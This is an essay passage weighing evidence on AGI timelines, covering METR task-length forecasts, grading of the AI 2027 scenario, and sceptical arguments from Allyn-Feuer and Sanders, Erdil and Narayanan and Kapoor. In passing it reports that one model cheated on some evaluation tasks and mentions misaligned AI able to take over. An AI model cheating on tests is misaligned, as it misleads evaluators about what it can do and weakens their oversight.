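Yudkowsky's question was demanding because it asked for the exact limit of what was possible. The panellists could easily have named something much more impressive, such as running a company. Their silence suggests that they did not know where the limit was, but they may still have had grounds for thinking that AGI lay well beyond it.

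Yudkowsky argued that each breakthrough leaves researchers almost as uncertain as before, because they still don't know how many more they need. That uncertainty matters even over three years. Suppose the missing discoveries have to come one after another and each takes two years on average. The chance of making them all within three years is 78% if one is missing, 44% if two are and 19% if three are. So two people who agree on the pace of research can still disagree widely about how likely AI is to arrive within three years.

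### Forecasts of how long a task AI can do

Forecasters have done better at predicting what AI will be able to do in a year or so, and most of the evidence comes from a measure that METR introduced in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI systems attempt the same ones. For each system, METR fits a curve that can be written as

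chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^steepness)

where the task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the steepness is a number that sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the system succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, and the AI itself usually works several times faster than a person.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. At 80% success, its horizon was only about 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The even chance of success is also an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

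The horizon of the best models has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period and 131 days since the start of 2023. METR then added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

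Several people had tried to forecast this figure. In January, the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March, a model with a horizon of around 12 hours had convinced her that she was being much too conservative. A working week is about 40 hours, which is at the top of her range, but at the latest doubling time, going from 24 to 40 hours would take less than three months. In an informal poll in late 2025, ten METR staff gave an average chance of only 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026.

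Others expected too much. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments that the horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it was only a little over two. Greenblatt (2025) acknowledged in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. By February 2026, a model had reached about 12 hours.

The largest miss was on the time horizon for problems that models solve without writing out any reasoning. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 predicted that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the new model's horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes.

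The measurements are also becoming less certain. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite took people 16 hours or more, and METR considered measurements above that length unreliable. In June 2026 it could not give a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

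The growth rate is more reliable than the individual time horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At the latest doubling time, an error that large shifts a forecast date by about four months.

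All of these forecasts covered a few years at most, and they extended a trend that had already lasted for years. They are weak evidence of how well people can predict an event that depends on discoveries no one has made yet.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

The scenario *AI 2027* made more varied predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) scores those for its first year. For each quantity, it compares the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace, so a score of 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, a preliminary analysis of newer data raised that figure to about 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

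A commenter in tdo's thread noticed one of the shortfalls in August 2025. In the scenario, the best system scored 85% by the end of that month on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best actual score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, which was roughly half the predicted gain.

Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own predictions, but they had published the numbers in advance, so anyone could check the results. Being a quarter or a third too fast is a modest error over one year, but the resulting delay grows over longer periods. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, this would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and in February they expected further delay because growth in computing power and in the number of researchers would slow.

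By November, Lifland and colleagues had changed their minds. They calculated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. Their calculation rests on METR's estimate for Anthropic, which outsiders can't fully check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

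The scores for 2025 are good evidence that people who follow AI closely can predict the next year's progress reasonably well. But they can't show whether the scenario is right about superintelligence, because none of the scored predictions covers it.

### Results on real research tasks

METR's standard tasks come with complete instructions and a test that a computer can score. Everyday work is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how AI agents did on tasks given to them by the company's own researchers. In October the agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75%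 of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, uses these figures to argue that forecasters have relied on misleading charts. Naam compared time horizons, meaning the length of the longest tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. He estimated a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, while his central estimate for work inside OpenAI was about 12 minutes, a 133-fold gap. When he compared the same models, the gap was still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

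Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he converted their scores on an index of AI capability into task lengths. Critics replied that the index might be the wrong measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the delegated tasks might be impossible. If one task in five were impossible, no system could succeed on more than 80% of them. Correcting for these problems could shrink the gap, but the correction would have to be a very large factor to close it.

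The two sets of results are compatible. A forecaster can predict a benchmark score well and still be wrong about how much real work a system with that score can do. OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, so the gap between benchmarks and real work is not evidence that progress has stopped.

### Near-term predictions that failed

Some well-known predictions about AI failed even though their dates were only a few years away. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Nine years later, radiologists' jobs showed no sign of disappearing. AI had become good at reading scans, which is a narrow task that can be tested, but that was not enough to replace radiologists, who also do procedures, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the results.

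Many executives and engineers also expected driverless cars to be widespread long before now. Companies run driverless taxis in some cities, but General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, Cruise, in 2024. The cars could handle ordinary roads years before they could handle rare situations, which developers could not fully list in advance. These unfamiliar situations were part of the reason a technology that seemed nearly finished took many more years.

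In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. It wasn't doing so across the industry by that September. He was extending a visible trend and got its direction right, but his main mistake was overestimating its speed. This fits Todd's finding that company leaders' six-month predictions tended to take six to 18 months to come true.

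Predictions of AGI itself have failed by more. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation. The predicted date was only a few years away, but decades of discoveries separated the AI of 1970 from such a machine. In March 2024 Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. At the end of 2025, the model with the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks still failed about half of the tasks that take an engineer five hours.

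People remember these failures because they were striking, just as they remember Rutherford's "moonshine", so we can't use them to estimate how often near-term predictions fail. They do show that a near-term prediction can be wrong when it depends on missing discoveries or untested conditions. That gives the sceptic some of the evidence she needs to repair her argument. It is a reason to distrust a confident claim about 2029, but it still doesn't make 2060 a better guess.

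### From task lengths to transformative AI

Using METR's trend to estimate a date for transformative AI requires assuming what time horizon such AI would need. The table shows when the horizon would reach various lengths if it starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and keeps growing at a constant rate.

| Task length for a person | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | Mid-2027 | End of 2027 |
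| One year of work | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 |
| Ten years of work | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2031 |

Every date is within five years, so none of these is a long-range forecast by the ten-year definition. But it is hard to know which row matters. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used METR's trend to predict when AI could replace a leading company's software engineers. In August they added other methods, partly because, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains, nobody knows what horizon corresponds to that ability, or whether any finite horizon does. They also mention strong disagreement about whether the doubling time will keep shrinking.

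Equal steps on METR's chart need not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no existing measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. A smooth trend in test results could therefore reflect steady, accelerating or slowing growth in underlying ability.

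An AI system may also pass a test because the test was easier than people thought. Before 1997, some people expected that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov using methods that had little other use. Yudkowsky thought people had learned more about chess from this than about progress towards AGI. He thought AlphaGo, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, was stronger evidence because its methods were more general.

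METR warns against reading too much into its chart. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a professional's job for a day, because the people METR timed were closer to new hires, who lack an experienced employee's background knowledge. METR's standard tasks are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and AI's ability varies greatly between fields. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that a computer can't score.

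In its November update, METR tested AI on some work that requires more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved AI at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts. This method is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm or hard to define, as it is when choosing a new direction for research.

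Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on how many discoveries it takes to overcome. If current methods gradually extend to judgement, transformative AI could be close, even though it would be unprecedented. If AI needs a new way of learning, the dates in the table may be a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive. A forecaster who is confident about 2029 and a sceptic who is confident that 2029 is too early both have to defend a view on how many discoveries are needed, and neither can rely on the accuracy of past forecasts about task length.

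OpenAI's own goals will give a partial test. In autumn 2025 it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company succeeded by its own measurements. A month later, however, its agents were still completing fewer than half of the two- to four-hour tasks unaided. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That is only 15 months away, but people at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and METR found AI to be weakest at that kind of judgement.

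## Reasons for expecting late arrival that do not rest on ignorance

A sceptic can argue for late arrival without appealing to ignorance, by listing the work that remains before AI transforms civilisation and arguing that it will take decades. This is a much better argument, but it is also a forecast, often one that reaches twenty years ahead. If she dismisses predictions of early arrival as guesswork, she has to hold her own forecast to the same standard.

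### A chain of ten steps

The most precise argument of this kind is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already working at scale by 2043, which they called "transformative AGI". They named ten events that must all happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

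| Event by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier events | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
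| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by advising one | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". It is also very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. If they overestimated the chance of failure at every step by a factor of two, so that a 60% chance of success should be 80% and a 90% chance should be 95%, the product rises from 0.4% to 12%.

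Correlation between the steps can have an even larger effect. Suppose there are ten steps and each has a 58% chance, which is about the average in the table. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten is 0.4%. Now suppose they depend on a shared cause, such as how much computing AGI needs. There is an even chance that AGI is easy, in which case each step has a 90% chance, and an even chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 26% chance. Any single step still has a 58% chance, but

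chance of all ten = ½ × 0.90¹⁰ + ½ × 0.26¹⁰ = 17%

Multiplying is still correct here if each figure is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. Every success is evidence that AGI is easy, so the right figures would be 58% for the first step, 76% for the second, 85% for the third and nearly 90% after that.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and say their figures allow for earlier successes. They assumed, for instance, that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's. They also argue that earlier successes make some later steps less likely, because once AGI was in sight, governments would be more likely to regulate it and rival states more likely to go to war. Both points are fair, and the second lowers the product of the probabilities.

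The third step depends heavily on a single disputed number. They estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and they are 80% confident that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They think computing hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and will improve by a factor of 100 at most, so this step succeeds only if AGI needs about a thousandth of the brain's computing. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve over the powers of ten, with the same 80% range, the chance of that is 17%, almost exactly their figure.

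But other forecasters, including some who expect AGI late, use a much lower estimate of the brain's computation, about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Davidson's estimate of 10²⁴ operations over a person's first 30 years implies the same rate. Using that number in the same calculation raises the chance for the third step from 17% to around 75% or 80%, and the final product from 0.4% to about 2%. The chance for chip production should also rise, since AGI would need fewer chips.

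The strict definition also keeps the product low. It excludes superhuman AGI that is expensive to run and AGI without robots, although either might double the pace of science or be able to take over. Leaving out the steps for running costs, robots and mass production, and keeping every other figure the same, gives a 9% probability by 2043.

None of the ten steps was settled by the end of 2026. AI agents can finish many software tasks that take a person a week, so the first step looks more likely than it did in 2023, but they still struggle with open-ended research. None of the listed derailments has stopped AI progress so far. If those risks were spread evenly over the twenty years, getting through the first four years would raise the chance of avoiding all of them from 38% to about 46%. The gain is probably smaller, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect war and regulation to become more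 likely as AGI gets closer.

This argument multiplies ten long-range forecasts, so it is of little use to someone who distrusts them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders don't share that distrust, and they list their own forecasting successes, including a top prize for Sanders in a technology forecasting tournament. They also agree with the judges that "it's prudent to avoid high confidence in any scenario", which is hard to reconcile with their estimate of 0.4%. If they allowed a one in ten chance that a judge who said 30% had the better estimate, their own would rise to 3.4%. The argument gives good reason to doubt that AI and robots will be doing nearly all human work cheaply by 2043. A chance of a few per cent, or perhaps ten, is defensible on this evidence, but the inputs aren't precise enough to support a chance below 1%.

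### Missing abilities and new science

Other sceptics point to things AI cannot do yet. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, written in late 2024, argues that people who see rapid progress tend to forget how far AI still has to go, and compares it to a speedboat crossing the Pacific. It lists tasks that nobody would then have thought of giving to an AI, such as managing a room of third-graders, writing a tightly plotted novel or finding out why a team was underperforming. Developers test AI on self-contained tasks with clear right answers, which are also the easiest tasks to train it on.

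The essay describes a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win every event, until someone notices that it has never faced an opponent or played with a teammate and can only carry out plans made in advance.

One reader replied that AI could not do several of the listed tasks mainly because it lacked access, and that an AI given a team's emails and messages might diagnose the team's problems quite well. The reader thought the argument showed that timelines are hard to predict, rather than that AGI is far away. That seems right for tasks nobody has tried AI on. Nobody knows how hard those tasks will be, which is a reason to spread probability over a wider range of arrival dates. To argue for later dates, a sceptic has to show that such tasks usually turn out to need new discoveries.

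Second Thoughts offers one example. Making models larger was not enough for them to learn to sustain long chains of reasoning, and OpenAI needed a new training method to build its o1 model. But o1 came out within 20 months of GPT-4. The example supports the claim that more breakthroughs are needed, and also suggests they can come quickly.

The pace of the remaining breakthroughs matters as much as their number. If three successive breakthroughs take two years each on average, they will probably not all come within three years, but there is an 88% chance of having all three within ten. A sceptic who says "we are several breakthroughs away" has therefore given a reason to doubt arrival by 2029, but to cast doubt on arrival by 2036 she also has to explain why the breakthroughs will be slow.

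Some sceptics argue that large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots and agents, can never become AGI, so researchers will have to find and develop a fundamentally different approach. In 2025 the most confident of them put the chance of AGI within seven years below 0.1%. Their opponents answer that a new approach can progress far in seven years, since OpenAI published its first GPT model in 2018 and by 2025 AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have sounded absurd in 2018. The sceptics can reply that language models have now had eight years and an enormous amount of money and still aren't AGI, so an approach that starts from nothing will probably need more than seven years.

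That reply is reasonable, but it only covers the case in which language models fail. Suppose someone is 75% sure that they will fail, and gives AGI no chance within seven years if they do. If she gives it a 20% chance if they don't, her overall estimate is 5%, fifty times higher than 0.1%. An estimate of 0.1% would require her to be almost certain that current methods cannot lead to AGI, and the sceptics' evidence is far too weak to justify that. The sceptics also tend to require that AGI be as reliable as a person and learn from as few examples, but AI could transform research without meeting either condition.

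Sceptics had cited the poor performance of AI agents on long tasks. Events in 2026 weakened that part of the case for late arrival, but not all of it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes how quickly performance improved in software engineering. It raises the estimated chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

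One reason to expect late arrival is evidence that AI does worse on open-ended tasks than on tasks that are easy to verify. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents fell short on work that nobody could score automatically. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reported that expert reviewers had "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading agents produced, and described a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the nature of a similar gap, between clean and messy work, as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Experiments that try to measure this gap include a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff,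 suppliers and government paperwork.

This is the best current evidence that something important is missing, and researchers can check it again soon. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve. If agents keep failing at open-ended research, it would be reasonable to be fairly confident that transformative AI won't arrive in the next two or three years. These failures are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because nobody has shown that the gap will take more than a few years to close.

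### Erdil's bottlenecks

Ege Erdil accepts that AI is improving quickly but expects shortages of computing power and data to hold it back. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025), he gave a median estimate of about 20 years until remote work is fully automated, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten.

No test measures how close AI is to automating remote work, so he first asks which trend to extrapolate. The share of the US economy that goes to workers has hardly moved, and extending that trend gives a date a century or more away. He prefers to extrapolate revenue. He estimates that the world pays remote-capable workers about $20 trillion a year, while buyers spent about $100 billion on NVIDIA's AI processors in 2024. Closing that gap requires between seven and eight doublings. That would take seven or eight years if NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, but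 centuries if it kept adding about the same amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023.

Erdil considers the second figure far too pessimistic, but he also considers the first unrealistic because fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom ended. He therefore assumes the growth rate falls by around 30% with each doubling.

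He overstates the case when he says that any allowance for a slowdown would lead to a multi-decade timeline. Suppose the next doubling takes a year. Seven doublings then take seven years if growth doesn't slow, ten if the growth rate falls by 10% after each doubling, and 26 if it falls by 30%. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of 30%, and a single comparison with the dotcom boom is weak support for that figure. Both sides now use this kind of evidence, though. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added revenue to its forecasting model, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains, though it prefers a method based on how much AI speeds up coding.

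Erdil makes a separate estimate from computing power. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces, because computers' advantage over people shrinks as tasks become more like ordinary work. Computers are billions of times faster at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at jobs such as online research. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, all the brains in the world perform roughly 10²⁵. NVIDIA's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, some 2,000 times less. If hardware keeps improving at its current rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on it, AI's computing power would pass the human total in about 20 years.

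The main threat to Erdil's timeline is a "software-only singularity", in which AI takes over AI research, better software produces better AI researchers, and progress speeds up enormously without many more chips. He doubts this will happen, mainly because a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote work, so AI won't automate it much earlier. He also argues that researchers need not only ideas but also computing power for experiments. Nathan Lambert, who also writes about AI research, reached a similar view in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). He expected at least a year of rapid progress and thought AI was helping to improve itself, but denied that this would lead to a sudden take-off.

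Erdil called his own arguments here "not very strong". He put the chance of a tenfold speed-up of this kind over the next decade at about 10%, or roughly 50% if his arguments failed.

Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has since moved towards earlier dates. In a November 2026 podcast with Kokotajlo (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), he gave 2040 as his median for full automation, about five years earlier than his 2025 estimate. He now puts the chance of a software-only singularity at 10–20% over three years. His earlier and current estimates may not describe exactly the same event, but taken at face value they imply that the yearly chance has risen from about 1% to between 3% and 7%. Kokotajlo puts the chance over the same three years above 50%.

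Much of their disagreement is about how to read METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that even if AI progress continued at its recent pace without speeding up further, a company would probably prefer AI researchers to the best human ones by the end of 2027. If Erdil is right that experiments are the bottleneck, that pace should become harder to sustain as AI takes over more of the thinking. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) also urges caution because Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, though that doesn't by itself make the estimate wrong.

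Scepticism about forecasts weakens Erdil's argument less than it weakens the chain of ten steps, because he never claimed much confidence. His case supports a median arrival date of around 2040 and a serious chance of arrival much sooner. Anyone who cites him to show that transformative AI can't arrive this decade is claiming more than he did.

### Slow effects from fast progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are often cited as sceptics about timelines, focus their argument on what happens after AI becomes capable. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) separates four stages: researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and society gradually reorganises around them. They expect the whole process to take decades but give no probabilities.

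Some people who expect AI to arrive late cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who simply replaced steam engines with motors gained little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

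Adoption is even slower for risky uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it relied partly on the doctors' diagnosis. Hospitals that have been through this will want long trials before they trust the next tool.

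Counting users can hide how slowly people adopt AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In September 2025, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology reported that almost a year after OpenAI put "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Use of these models jumped when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. So some barriers to adoption disappear after one change to a product, while others, such as the need to rebuild a factory or rewrite a law, can take decades to overcome.

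The newsletter says the argument does not depend on AI progress hitting a wall, because effects would be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". The argument is therefore about when AI's effects arrive, and it is compatible with AGI arriving in 2030. Erdil gave the two events different dates. In 2025, his median was about 2045 for automating remote work and between 2055 and 2060 for US economic growth above 5% a year, according to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*.

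*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) similarly gives separate dates for acceptable and near-perfect AI performance on ordinary office tasks. Workers judged AI's output on text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Success rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The paper puts near-perfect success several years later and warns that adoption could take substantially longer.

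How much slow adoption delays transformative AI depends on the marker used. Slow adoption matters most for permanent unemployment for half the population, which requires employers everywhere to adopt AI. It matters somewhat for a doubling of the pace of technological progress, because AI might design drugs quickly while clinical trials still took years. It hardly matters for AI that could take over if misaligned, because such a system would only have to exist inside one company, which would already be using it.

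The AI Futures Project disputes even the economic part. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that advanced AI would not spread slowly once it existed, and denies that there are strict "speed limits" on progress. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, where the two groups later looked for points they shared, the AI Futures Project expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while the normal-technology group expects gradual, year-on-year improvement. The history of electricity favours the gradual view for technologies that people have to learn to use. It is a weaker guide to AI that, unlike electric motors, could do the reorganising itself.

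In a footnote to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They thought then that the field was nowhere close to that. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues said they took self-improvement seriously and wanted early warning of it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change.

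They are also wary of long-range forecasts. When the *AI 2027* team asks them to describe 2035 or 2045, they decline because, they say, such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. Yet "decades, not years" is a claim about 2035. They can defend it as the usual pattern for technologies of this kind. That pattern is a good reason to expect most workplaces to change slowly even after AGI arrives, but almost no reason to expect AGI itself to arrive late.

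## Burden of proof and doubts about using probabilities

Some sceptics think they do not need to show that AGI will arrive late, because people who expect it soon are making an extraordinary claim and so carry the burden of proof. This confuses the evidence a person needs to believe something with the evidence a government needs to restrict people because of it.

To believe that AGI is likely by 2036, a person needs enough evidence to raise her starting probability that far. A government needs more evidence to ban companies from training certain models, because it has to justify the ban to the people it would harm. Similarly, a court may acquit a man whom the jury thinks 80% likely to be guilty, but a bank that has seen the same evidence can still refuse to hire him as a cashier. The case for AGI arriving early could be too weak to justify a ban but strong enough to justify paying ten people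 to plan for early arrival.

People who confuse the two burdens can end up treating an unproved claim as false. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* describes how this happens with probabilities. A careful forecaster reserves some probability for Knightian uncertainty, meaning possible gaps in her picture of the world that she can't account for directly. Suppose she puts 30% on arrival by 2036, 30% on no arrival by then, and 40% on not knowing (invented figures). In practice, according to the essay, people often count the unknown share against whichever side they think has to prove its case. Someone who thinks early arrival needs proving will report a 30% chance of it, and someone who thinks late arrival needs proving will report 70%. They have the same evidence, so the whole gap comes from where they place the burden of proof.

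### Turning "that's too wild" into a starting probability

Karnofsky's first reaction to forecasts of transformative AI this century was that they were too wild to accept without very good arguments. He thinks this reaction usually reflects a real argument, that some simple way of looking at the matter makes the claim very unlikely. For example, a founder's claim that her start-up will be the next Google has a low starting probability because a huge number of start-ups never come close. She can then try to raise that probability by explaining what is different about her company.

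In 2021 he argued that AI able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about a two in three chance by 2100. He also thought it at least 50% likely that such AI would soon end humanity's position as the main force in world events. If it did, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever took over could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Overall, he put the chance that this is the most important century in history, in one sense or another, at 15–30%.

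Counting centuries gives a very low starting probability to the claim that this century is the most important. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, and only one can be the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance for any one century falls below one in ten million.

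Karnofsky answers that anyone who expects civilisation to last billions of years must also believe that they live near its beginning, which is itself an unusual time. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and he argues that it can't keep growing at today's rate beyond about another 80 centuries. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, each of those centuries has about a one in 1,000 chance of being the one in which this happens. He accepts that he still bears a heavy burden of proof.

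The burden of proof is much lighter if we start from Davidson's central estimates for AI research. The table uses Bayes' rule to show how strong the further evidence has to be in each case.

| Starting point | Starting probability | Karnofsky's claim | How many times likelier the evidence must be if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting centuries, after his adjustments | 0.1% | 15–30% | About 180 to 430 |
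| AI research, by 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.3 |
| AI research, by 2060 | 13% | 50% | 7 |
| AI research, by 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

The heavy burden of proof in the first row applies to claims about the whole future of civilisation. AI that doubled the pace of research in 2036 would be transformative, but it would not necessarily make this the most important century. A sceptic who uses the first row to argue against an arrival date must therefore assume that AI's arrival would permanently settle civilisation's future. Counting centuries also makes the 22nd century as unlikely as the 21st to be the most important.

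Economic growth gives a different reason for doubt. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for 200 years, while the kind of AI Karnofsky describes might imply growth of 100% a year or more. If such a large change were close, growth should already be speeding up, but in 2021 it was stagnating in the most developed economies. Karnofsky found this argument reasonable and said it made him especially sceptical that such AI would arrive by 2036.

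His main answer is that growth has mostly accelerated throughout economic history. One Open Philanthropy model that extends this trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. But its author warns that it can't fully account for events as sudden as the industrial revolution, and economists dispute whether the old data show steady acceleration or a few separate jumps. A second report from the same organisation found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. Growth could also stay ordinary for some years after AGI arrives, while businesses adopt it.

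Karnofsky's broader objection is that such arguments are too general. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusts any reasoning that would reliably convince them that they don't. This is a good objection to a sceptic whom no evidence could persuade. It is weaker against someone who starts with a low probability, since that approach will mislead a few people in unusual times but work well for everyone else.

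### Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction forecasts

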